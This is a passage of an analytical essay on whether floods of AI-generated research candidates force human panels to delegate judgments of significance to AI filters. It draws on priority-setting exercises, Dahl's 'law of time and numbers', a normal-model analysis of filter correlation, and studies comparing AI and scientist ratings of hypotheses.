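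OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group said the manuscripts included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but according to International Business Times Australia, the group has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI has also promised to support workshops and conferences where researchers can examine the results. Some mathematicians object to more than the workload. After OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners published an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. If part of that purpose is for people to understand why something is true, a correct proof does little to serve it when nobody reads the proof.

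There may be no backlog where a machine can check a result completely. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which involves finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a set number of steps apart. A public table lists the best known network for 126 combinations of the two limits. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 cells. DeBardeleben cautions that older records are incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the rise. Still, nobody needed to deliberate about the 192 improvements, because everyone had already agreed that a larger network was better.

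### Agents inside the AI companies

Research on AI itself is another field where much of the work can be done on a computer. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to internal measurements cited by DeBardeleben. OpenAI also reported faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter. These figures are preliminary and self-reported. More computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and more activity does not necessarily produce more knowledge.

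The ratio counts hours of work, so it can't show how many new directions the agents proposed. An agent that spends a day running an experiment that a researcher designed adds nothing to the list of candidates. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, which is consistent with the ratio. Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads, but this doesn't show how many directions Claude proposed either, because a model can lead a project that a person chose.

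The ratio does mean that people have less time to supervise each piece of work. At 3.1 to one, agents work nearly 25 hours for each researcher's working day. A researcher who spent an hour a day reviewing the results would have to skim most of them or accept a summary. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight and adjusting the direction. A director can set the year's broad priorities while agents settle hundreds of smaller questions about what to try next, and some of those choices will determine which results the director hears about.

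### Ideas were already plentiful

Even before AI, scientists had plenty of ideas. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its essay that most scientists have no shortage of them and struggle to know which to pursue. The cystic fibrosis and Dutch exercises both collected far more questions than anyone could pursue, with little help from language models. A workshop that can discuss only 30 questions leaves out most of the candidates whether there are 1,000 or 40,000.

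The number of candidates affects whether people can sort them all themselves. If one person spent two minutes on each, enough to read a short summary and sort it, the 986 cystic fibrosis questions would take about 33 hours, or less than a week of full-time work. The 40,696 drug pairs would take 1,357 hours, or about eight months. A steering group could read all the cystic fibrosis questions once and argue about which to merge, but it would probably need software to remove most of the drug pairs before anyone looked at them. The doctors in the drug project worked from a list filtered this way, and never saw the 32,445 pairs with a score of 1 or 2.

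The public could not sort the questions for the Dutch agenda itself. AI could create the same problem for many more exercises, including small ones run by a charity with one part-time coordinator.

### When the laboratory is slower than the panel

In laboratory science, testing candidates often takes longer than discussing them. Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck and argues that it is getting worse in most disciplines. Many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need, and cells grow no faster than before. The company builds the agents and is investing in automated laboratories, so it has an interest in presenting the problem this way, but its leukaemia study supports the point. Oncologists looked at 30 candidates and the laboratory tested five, and it might still have tested only five if they had looked at 300.

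This weakens the claim that human deliberation holds back AI-accelerated research, at least in biology and medicine. If nobody can test more than a few candidates a year, a panel that meets for 18 months and agrees on ten priorities may not delay anything. The trials that follow a Top 10 list usually take longer than producing the list.

When tests are scarce, however, each choice matters more. DeBardeleben divides selection into two stages. Agents first decide which of their own ideas deserve more computing, where a mistake does little harm. Then someone admits a small number of proposals to a laboratory or a telescope, where time spent on a poor choice is lost. A priority setting partnership belongs at the second stage. As the queue grows, it must reject more proposals because the number of places stays the same.

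DeBardeleben also considers the objection that if AI makes reasoning easy, it should make selection easy too, since selecting is a kind of reasoning. He accepts that agents could greatly improve the analysis, but replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution. He seems right about measurement, but his point about institutions depends on whether people need to make the choice themselves or only approve it.

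The balance between the two limits may also shift. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind cautions that such laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited only to some fields. Where they work, they will be able to test more of what agents propose, and choosing what to test will delay research more than it does now. The essay raises, but does not answer, the question of what national funders should do when agents rank the top hypotheses for a whole field and attach very expensive plans for testing them.

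### How many of the candidates are distinct

A count of candidate directions overstates the work of reviewing them if many are nearly the same, because a panel could discuss one version and drop the rest.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. Tang and Yang used five idea-generating set-ups, one modelled on Co-Scientist, with five language models to produce 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from five published papers, with instructions to produce something new. In one set-up, the agents were told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

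To measure variety, Tang and Yang turned each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between every pair of ideas in an area. The distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so identical ideas have a distance of 0. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers in the same areas, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The pattern held in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

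Average distance is bad at detecting duplicates, so even a small drop can reflect many of them. If 1,000 ideas were really ten ideas repeated 100 times each, any one idea would be identical to 99 of the other 999, and the average distance would be only about 10% lower than for 1,000 different ideas spaced equally far apart. A drop of 7.5% could therefore mean that all the AI ideas were slightly more alike or that many were copies. To tell which, someone would have to count the pairs of ideas that are closer together than some small distance.

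*IDE AAAgent* (2026), which presents a method for generating more varied research ideas, claims more directly that existing systems often produce ideas very close to one another, or else many that are trivial, unsound or unclear. Its method is meant to solve this problem, so the claim needs independent support. Near-duplicates are plausibly common, but neither work establishes what share of AI candidates they make up.

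Tang and Yang have firmer evidence that the ideas stay close to where they started. They compared the AI ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the same starting papers. The AI ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from the starting papers, and the human papers were 0.410 away. The AI ideas also covered 28.5% of the most common research topics of the following year, while the human papers covered 36.5%. Some of the gap in distance may arise because a human paper can cite a starting paper in passing and be about something else, which would make human research look more exploratory than it is.

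The ideas from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 varied less than the matching human papers, with an average spread of 0.518 against 0.585. This was the widest gap of the five models, even though the other four were small ones that anyone can download. Mixing models helped only a little. The average distance between ideas from different models in the same area was 0.570, still below the human figure, so a funder who asked several AI systems for proposals would get less variety than the number of systems suggests.

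Running one system for longer seems to have a similar limit. *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) describes a materials science model that builds a network of linked concepts before it proposes a hypothesis. Its answers were two to three times as varied as those of the models it was compared with. With more computing time, however, it mainly found new links between distant concepts within a bounded range. DeBardeleben, who describes runs of up to 2,000 rounds, adds that after a few hundred rounds the network kept gaining concepts but got no farther from its starting point.

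This is compatible with an earlier result in *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks* (2025), where a related system kept adding concepts and links over hundreds of rounds with no sign of running out, because a system can produce distinct candidates for as long as it runs while covering roughly the same ground. New links between known ideas can still be valuable. For example, the proposal to use vorinostat for liver fibrosis connected a known cancer drug with a known disease, and Peltz had missed it.

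Similarity among candidates partly helps a panel with 30 places, because software can group similar proposals, as one of Co-Scientist's agents does, and the panel can discuss one from each group. The panel would then miss fewer distinct questions than the total number of proposals suggests, provided patients would also regard the grouped questions as the same.

The narrowness is harder to deal with because reading more candidates does not help. DeBardeleben warns that every project on a list can look sensible even if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and he recommends reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could expose it. A list can also be narrow in what it treats as important. Systems that start from published papers will probably propose much of what researchers already study, and the James Lind Alliance exists because patients often wanted answers to other questions.

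## If people cannot review every candidate, has the choice been delegated to AI?

When a panel has time to discuss only 25 of 10,000 candidate questions, the other 9,975 must be handled some other way. If an AI system handles them, it seems to have taken over most of the choice, even if the panel still votes at the end. This would be de facto delegation, in which a filter settles judgments of significance although nobody decided to hand them over.

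The argument that overload leads to this has six steps.

1. In each round of priority setting, AI systems can propose more candidate directions than a panel can discuss.
2. If the panel does not discuss a candidate, a filter settles whether it stays in the running.
3. So filters settle most candidates.
4. When there are too many candidates for people to read, the filter will be an AI system.
5. A filter that ranks research questions makes significance judgments.
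6. So overload forces people to hand most significance judgments to AI.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that panels cannot review every candidate. It does not show that an AI system has to do the filtering, or that sorting candidates always requires judging their importance.

### A hundred days of meetings

Suppose 25 people consider 1,000 candidates, and each person speaks for two minutes about each one. The meeting lasts

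25 × 2 × 1,000 = 50,000 minutes,

which is 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour days.

The political scientist Robert Dahl calculated in *On Democracy* (1998) how long an assembly would last if every citizen spoke once for ten minutes. With 5,000 citizens, the total is again 50,000 minutes, this time because of the number of people. He concluded that the more citizens a democracy has, the less they can take part directly and the more authority they must delegate, which he called the "law of time and numbers". Electronic communication does not help much because it can remove distance but not the limits of time, as Dahl had already pointed out in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984).

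Dahl's citizens can elect representatives, who form a meeting small enough for everyone to speak. But electing representatives does not help when there are too many items to review, because 25 elected members would face the same 1,000 items as 25 volunteers.

Two minutes per person is a generous allowance, because a few people usually do most of the talking. Dahl warned against reading his table too literally for this reason, and he quotes a study of Vermont town meetings in which 45 of the 139 people present spoke. But even at ten minutes per question for the whole room, roughly what the erythromelalgia workshop planned, 1,000 candidates would take 21 eight-hour days, far more than most patients or clinicians could give. In the shorter meeting, as Dahl notes, those who speak also become de facto representatives of those who do not, and nothing ensures that they are typical.

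A panel that receives more candidates than it can discuss in each round cannot catch up in later rounds either. If 1,000 arrive per round and the panel can discuss 25, the backlog grows by 975 per round. Doubling the panel's capacity reduces that only to 950. Some old questions will go out of date and won't need discussion, but otherwise the backlog stops growing only if the panel has a rule for discarding candidates. A panel that refuses to adopt a filter still has one in practice, because taking candidates in order of arrival or by lottery also determines which ones are discussed.

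If 10,000 candidates arrive and the panel discusses 25, the filter has rejected the other 9,975, or 99.75%. That figure probably exaggerates what the panel has lost, because many of those candidates may be ones anybody would reject. The doctors in Google's drug project, for example, might well have agreed with most of Co-Scientist's low scores. The loss depends on how many of the 9,975 the panel would have liked.

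### How much depends on the filter

If the panel had unlimited time, it could rate all 10,000 candidates itself. The correlation between those ratings and the filter's scores, *r*, would be 1 if the two matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. The model assumes that the ratings and the scores each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses this model to study how drug companies pick molecules to develop.

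If only the top 1% pass, a candidate needs a score about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The average score of those that pass is higher. For a normal distribution, it equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share that passes:

0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67.

The panel's ratings rise with the filter's scores only in proportion to *r*, so the panel's average rating of the 100 candidates that pass would be 2.67*r* standard deviations above the mean. The same model predicts how many of the panel's own 100 favourites would pass.

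| Correlation *r* | Average panel rating of the 100 that pass (standard deviations above the mean) | Panel's own top 100 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | about 13 |
| 0.7 | 1.87 | about 27 |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | about 54 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 100 |

If *r* is 0.5, the panel gets a list that looks strong but omits about 87 of the 100 candidates it would have liked best. The panel cannot notice this because it sees only the candidates that passed.

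Better filtering can help more than extra candidates. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more than screening ten times as many molecules to increase the share of selected molecules that would succeed. When the correlation was very low, extra molecules barely helped. The average ratings behave similarly. If the number of candidates rises from 10,000 to 100,000 for the same 100 places, the average rises from 2.67*r* to 3.37*r*. With *r* at 0.3, that is an increase from 0.80 to 1.01 standard deviations. Raising *r* to 0.4 with the original 10,000 candidates gives 1.07.

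Nobody can observe *r* directly for a real panel, although researchers have begun to compare AI rankings with human ones on smaller sets. The model also holds the panel's judgment fixed, but many participants in the Australian workshop changed their priorities after hearing from others. A filter that predicts what people want before they talk may therefore poorly predict what they would want afterwards.

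### Cheap reasoning and scarce authority

DeBardeleben calls the wider change a "scarcity inversion". As machine reasoning becomes plentiful, the scarce resources are the ability to choose worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, the ability to work out which claims the evidence supports, and accountable authority. He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The research programme picks six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. The project leader may still have to choose between the candidate researchers would learn the most from and the one an urgent mission needs.

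The simulations remove 99.6% of the compositions, almost the same share as in the panel example, but they don't seem to set the laboratory's priorities. People had already decided that they wanted a material that survives, and the simulations mostly estimate which ones would. Choosing six of the remaining 40 takes much more judgment about what matters, because the programme has to weigh cost, urgency and what it hopes to learn. The schedule then removes four of the six for reasons that may have nothing to do with merit.

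The share of candidates a filter removes is a poor measure of how much judgment people have delegated to it. A simulation can sort materials by a property people have agreed on, such as whether they survive heat. Medical priorities are harder to sort this way because patients may disagree about whether longer life or lighter treatment matters more, which leaves no agreed property to test.

The objection that AI also reduces the work of selection is stronger than DeBardeleben's reply about institutional authority suggests. A program that ranks 10,000 proposals overnight would spare a panel months of meetings, but the panel would save that time by delegating the choice to the program. The institution keeps its formal authority, but its authority in practice depends on what it does with the ranking. DeBardeleben himself cites a warning that a fast, dense stream of agent actions can reduce human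 review to routine approval.

Some economists also expect human judgment to remain scarce. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them, and they argue that a bottleneck at any stage can lower total productivity. Their model treats human judgment, which includes weighing "practical and normative significance", as necessary. They state that this is an assumption, over a horizon of perhaps ten years, and that AI may eventually match human judgment. DeBardeleben's point about authority would still hold if it did, just as a judge's ruling is binding even when a clerk knows the law better.

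In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) describes science as the allocation of limited time, attention and money, and argues that machines cannot take over these choices because nobody can hold machines accountable. As a prediction, this seems too strong. A funder could already let a program choose its projects, though the funder would still be responsible if they turned out badly.

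### Deciding on criteria

The overload argument is weakest in its claim that the number of candidates forces people to use software. One person spending two minutes on each could sort 10,000 short summaries in about two months of full-time work, which a large funder could afford. With a million candidates, software becomes much harder to avoid.

A panel that cannot review every candidate could still discuss what makes a question worth asking and leave software to apply the answer. If 25 people speak in turn for two minutes each on 20 criteria, they need about two working days, however many candidates arrive. Legislatures do something similar when they pass a tax law and let officials apply it to millions of people. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) insist that people should decide which questions matter, but they accept that AI can make many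 routine choices if people set the standards and keep real authority to reject what it proposes.

For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that human activity releases in cities, researchers let AI apply one inclusion criterion to thousands of records, a task that people find hard to do consistently. The AI could also find many papers discussing effects that resembled feedback, but the researchers lacked clear criteria for including them. They concluded that people should not delegate a task until they have a clear basis for judging the output.

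Judgments of importance are closer to those in the feedback papers. A criterion such as "prefer questions that could lighten treatment" doesn't settle whether a small relief for every patient matters more than a large relief for a few. People often find out what they think of a principle by seeing which cases it favours. A panel could therefore try its criteria on a sample of candidates and revise them. This would take longer, but ten times as many candidates would not require ten times as much work.

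The panel also has to know which criteria the software uses. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) presents a tool that ranks hypotheses by how well they fit a field's direction, not by their intrinsic merit. Its developers warn that uncritical use could draw more researchers to popular topics and disadvantage new ones. They also found that it predicts best when a field is converging, which is when another paper on the same topic adds least. The tool may suit a researcher who wants to know where a field is going, but a funder that mistook its ranking for a measure of importance would favour popular topics without having decided to.

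Other common criteria leave out importance. In the survey behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists judged hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, but a hypothesis could do well on all three and still matter to very few people.

A filter can affect the choice without excluding anything. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes software that helps people oversee a large collection of AI-written papers. It displays review scores from another automated system and suggests that researchers spend more time on borderline papers than on the rest. This is a sensible way to save time if the scores are sound, but if a good paper gets a low score by mistake, people are less likely to read it and correct the score.

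### Duplicates and unwanted proposals

Many of the 10,000 candidates may be versions of one another. If they fell into 100 groups, a panel could discuss one candidate from each group for ten minutes and finish in about 17 hours. But if a workshop had room for only 25 candidates, each would have to represent 400 on average. The Dutch agenda had only about 85 originals for each question, and it still postponed most of its hard choices.

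A panel can also decline to look at proposals it did not ask for. Patients who collect 700 questions in a survey are no worse off when a computer generates 10,000 more. Before AI, nobody would have considered most of those extra questions, so it seems wrong to count them all as choices that AI has taken from people. A panel that ignores them may still miss good ideas. Tan points out that scientists with limited attention may never recognise real breakthroughs among millions of AI-generated papers. But if the panel knowingly accepts that risk, it has made the decision itself.

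This works only while people can tell which candidates came from people. Suppose an open survey receives 700 questions from patients and 9,300 from AI systems, and both kinds are equally likely to pass the filter. Patients' questions would fill about two of the 25 places at the workshop. A ban on AI-written text would be an imperfect solution, because some patients may use AI to help express a real concern, particularly if they are ill or writing in a second language.

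A panel also cannot stop others from acting on the candidates. A company can pursue whatever its own systems rank highest, and before a charity has agreed on its Top 10, the company's results may change which questions are worth asking.

### Scientists have always filtered

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argues in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientific progress does not come from anyone choosing an agenda for science as a whole. On this view, there would be little for AI to take over. Polanyi compares research to a group of people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They finish soonest if they work in sight of one another, so that each time one of them fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible. Dividing the pieces between them would fail, and putting one person in charge would limit the group to that person's ability. Scientists likewise choose their own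 problems in light of what others have published.

Scientists still filter one another's work. Referees and appointment committees judge it by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Polanyi observes that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception. He also recalls that physicists ignored some surprising experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, although they could find no fault in them, and he thinks they missed nothing by doing so. This filtering works without anyone understanding all of science, because each scientist can judge a small area and some of the work next to it, and the overlaps spread common standards from astronomy to medicine.

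Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of one, although the first atomic bomb was only a few months away. That summer, the body that advised on university funding asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The exercise ended a year later with little apparent effect.

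These examples are less convincing for the research that patients usually ask for. It is very hard to predict what a theory of space and time will be good for, but fairly easy to see who would benefit from knowing whether an inhaled drug is unnecessary. Polanyi left the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. One poor list, from an exercise he had opposed at the start, doesn't show that every list would be useless.

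He is right, though, that filtering is much older than AI. If a foundation's staff used to discard nine applications in ten and software now does it, the foundation has delegated a judgment, but patients have not lost a choice, because they never had a say in which applications were discarded.

The filter Polanyi describes consists of many scientists with partly different judgments, so if one journal rejects a researcher's paper, the researcher can try another. But if most funders used the same few AI models, the same proposal might be rejected everywhere.

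In Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, the helpers also need to see each piece as it goes in. Scientists cannot adjust their work to thousands of results they have had no time to read. For a similar reason, Heidari and Mohseni object to releasing results faster than the scientific community can examine them. Even science without a central agenda relies on people paying attention to one another's work, so it does not avoid the overload.

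### A test for de facto delegation

Every panel has some kind of filter, and a filter that removes materials which would melt may settle thousands of candidates without taking over anyone's priorities. De facto delegation to an AI filter has occurred when all of the following are true:

1. Nobody with authority over the agenda endorsed the filter's criteria.
2. A different but equally defensible filter would have changed the outcome.
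3. People who disagree with an exclusion have no way to contest it.

Endorsing the criteria means being able to state them plainly and accepting them. A board that buys a "quality score" without asking what goes into it has not endorsed its criteria, because the score could favour almost anything, including topics that are already popular.

Comparing filters helps to separate matters of fact from matters of priority. If every sensible filter would drop the same candidates, the choice of filter matters little. A panel can check this by running a second filter on the same set, and the two shortlists may differ widely. In the normal model, if two filters each have a correlation of 0.5 with the panel's judgment and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.25. If each passes 100 of 10,000 candidates, they will have about four in common. Filters built on similar language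 models would probably agree more often, but partly because they make the same mistakes. The panel should also compare the final priorities, since it might reach the same Top 10 from two different shortlists.

People who want to contest an exclusion need to know what the filter removed and why, and need a way to get a candidate back before the money is spent. Publishing the rejected candidates helps, but a list of 9,975 is of little use unless people can search it.

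The Australian cancer partnership did not delegate its choice in this sense. Other questions could well have reached the workshop under a different rule for counting the votes, but the steering group agreed on the rule, and the partnership published the 30 questions that did not go forward. Google's drug project is a less clear case. The researchers endorsed part of the filter by setting the pass mark, but the model produced the score. A patient who cared most about bone pain would have had no obvious way to challenge what the score measured.

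Heidari and Mohseni propose a different test. They point out that nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first, so they ask that a named person answer for each question pursued, endorse it for reasons they can state and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. Outsiders can check these things more easily than what went on in a researcher's mind. But a research director could honestly endorse 20 shortlisted questions, reject another five and never ask about the 9,975 that the filter removed. Heidari and Mohseni also want people to set the standards by which they judge AI proposals, and that requirement would cover the missing candidates if it applied to the filter too.

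The test for de facto delegation covers only choices that people hand over without deciding to. If a funder's board votes openly to let software choose its projects, and knows what criteria the software uses, it has delegated the choice deliberately, so the test doesn't cover it. Anyone who dislikes the result knows that the board is responsible.

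## How well do AI shortlists match what people would have chosen?

An AI filter does little harm if it keeps the candidates that people would have picked. Several research teams have tested this by comparing scientists' ratings of research ideas with automated scores. Ordinary language models match the ratings poorly, and a model trained on scientists' ratings does better. But scientists disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings, so it isn't obvious what would count as a good match.

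### Scientists and automated judges

The largest test is the survey mentioned earlier, reported by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They started from 121,640 recent preprints, two-thirds of them in biology and a fifth in medicine. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background but left out its hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses for each puzzle. Authors received five proposals for their own paper, rated each on novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and said how favourably they viewed adopting it. The team discarded careless answers and kept 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

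The scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt them. Likelihood of being true counted about two and a half times as much as novelty or feasibility. The preference for similar ideas is understandable, since scientists have presumably settled on the explanation they find most promising by the time they write a paper. But a filter trained on these ratings would probably favour what scientists already think.

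Bao and colleagues gave three AI judges the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. The judges scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores barely helped. Such bunched scores are a serious fault in a filter that has to pick out the top 1%. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, a filter with a correlation of 0.35 would let through only about seven of the panel's 100 favourites. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, all from 2025, so newer models may do better.

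The team then trained a small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, and tested whether it could tell which of two unseen hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct choices between two hypotheses | Novelty | Feasibility | Likelihood of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
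| Best existing preference model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

For comparison, in Bao and colleagues' study of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. The trained model did slightly better, but on a different task. It predicted how authors rated ideas about their own work, while the reviewers judged other people's papers. Still, software seems able to learn some of what scientists like in an idea.

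These percentages can be converted into a rough correlation. If the ratings and the model's scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

so 67% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.5. The test used neighbouring ideas in each scientist's ranking, which are hard to tell apart, so the true correlation may be higher. At 0.5, though, the filter in the earlier example still dropped most of the panel's favourites.

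Another kind of test checks whether a model can recognise the hypothesis that researchers actually pursued. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) took 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines and mixed each paper's hypothesis with 15 incorrect alternatives. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5, by then a year old, to pick the five most plausible. It ranked the published hypothesis first for 16.6% of the papers, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Its top five, almost a third of the candidates, included the published hypothesis for 41.7% of the papers, a modest gain over the 31% expected by chance.

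GPT-5 also did better than chance in head-to-head comparisons, although Rajwal and colleagues call its result worse than random. They report that the published hypothesis beat its rivals in only 37.4% of comparisons, but they counted a hypothesis outside the top five as losing to all 15 others. Under that rule, a random top five would score about 27%.

Seven smaller models did better without making any explicit judgment. Rajwal and colleagues measured how predictable the wording of each hypothesis was to a model, given the background and the research question, and counted the most predictable hypothesis as the model's choice. That choice matched the published hypothesis about a third of the time. One combination of model and scoring method reached 53.1%, but it was the best of 14, and the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

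Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that predictability may partly measure good writing, because experts wrote the real hypotheses and the alternatives may read less smoothly. The benchmark also shows only that somebody studied the real hypothesis and published the result, not that it was the one most worth studying. A funder that ranked proposals by predictability might well select fluent, familiar ones.

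### People change their ratings too

Scientists sometimes score the same idea differently when they rate it again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six came from an AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper by other researchers in the participant's field and appeared in both rounds, though participants did not know in advance that it would be repeated.

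The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. There is stronger evidence that individuals scored inconsistently. Test–retest reliability, which is 1 when everyone repeats their score exactly, was only 0.59. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that they had changed their mind. The weight that participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria did not change significantly, so they seem to have kept the same standards but applied them inconsistently.

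This inconsistency limits how closely any filter can match a single set of ratings. If a researcher with a reliability of 0.59 scored 10,000 ideas twice, the two top-100 lists would share only about 18 ideas. The AI judges in Bao and colleagues' survey may therefore have matched the scientists' settled views more closely than the correlation of 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by the square root of 0.59 gives about 0.46, though this correction is rough because the reliability comes from different people rating different ideas. Inconsistency matters less when hundreds of people vote, as in the Australian cancer partnership, because their individual errors partly cancel out.

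Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the score of the human idea, which hadn't changed, rose by more. Subtracting that rise eliminated the gain. They conclude that tuning a system to ratings from one moment brings only temporary gains. Their data don't rule out a lasting gain, however, because the confidence interval after the correction included an improvement of up to 0.45 points. Nearly half of the six ideas were also the same in both rounds, which left little room to improve.

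Ratings can change much more once people see what an idea leads to. In an earlier Stanford University study, reviewers scored AI research ideas above human ones without knowing which were which. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers then carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Each project took about 100 hours and ended in a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

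The average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.38 to 3.41 out of 10, while the average for the human ideas fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The AI ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness also fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The AI ideas ended below the human ideas on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, those differences were not statistically significant.

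Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once they had the results, they noticed poor performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The first scores predicted the later ones only weakly, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less afterwards. A filter that perfectly reproduced the first impressions would have favoured the AI ideas, and reviewers would have regretted some of its choices. Si and colleagues used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop may be a different size with current systems. But any filter trained on first impressions has the problem that they predict later judgments poorly. Kitcher's deliberators avoid part of this problem by hearing from experts before they settle their preferences, although experts can't know a study's results before it is run.

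Hiding the source of an idea is also difficult. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Reviewers who can usually tell which ideas came from AI may score them higher or lower for that reason. Any such bias probably affected the second Stanford round less, because people wrote all of the papers.

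### Filtering before the experts vote

All of these tests compare scores, but a filter also determines which candidates the experts score. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used AI models as a filter to help identify the most important scientific questions for 2026 in artificial intelligence, physics, chemistry, biology and economics, and the biggest breakthroughs of 2025.

1. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, each proposed 100 questions.
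2. The same six models voted, which cut the 600 proposals to 100.
3. Thirty people at graduate-student level and 70 AI agents voted with equal weight, which left 30.
4. Ten professors and 30 AI agents chose ten of those. Each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's.

Zhao and colleagues compared human and AI votes in the field of artificial intelligence. In the final round, the professors and the agents largely agreed about past breakthroughs but agreed less about future questions. The distance between their voting patterns was 0.21 for breakthroughs and 0.35 for questions, where 0 means identical. Seven of the ten professors, but none of the 30 agents, voted for a question about how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable in the real world.

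The weighting protected that question in the last round, when seven professors' votes were worth 49 points and all the agents together could have given it only 30. It would have been more vulnerable in the round before, when agents held 70 of the 100 equal votes. If the six models had rejected it at the start, no human voter would have seen it.

Zhao and colleagues' method does progressively increase human oversight, as they say, but the largest cut came before any human voted. They did not ask the professors to review the 500 proposals that the models had removed, so nobody knows how many the professors would have restored. GPT-5 also played all thirty agents, with different specialisms and backgrounds, so the group was less diverse than its size implies.

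A good filter can't make up for a narrow set of proposals either. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) reconstructed 11,683 human ideas from papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of a few earlier papers behind each idea and asked them for a new idea. Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model.

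The difference is large, but the instructions given to the models may have increased it. Chen and colleagues asked the models to find research gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages connecting those papers. The human ideas also came from finished, published work, so the comparison leaves out ideas that researchers considered and dropped.

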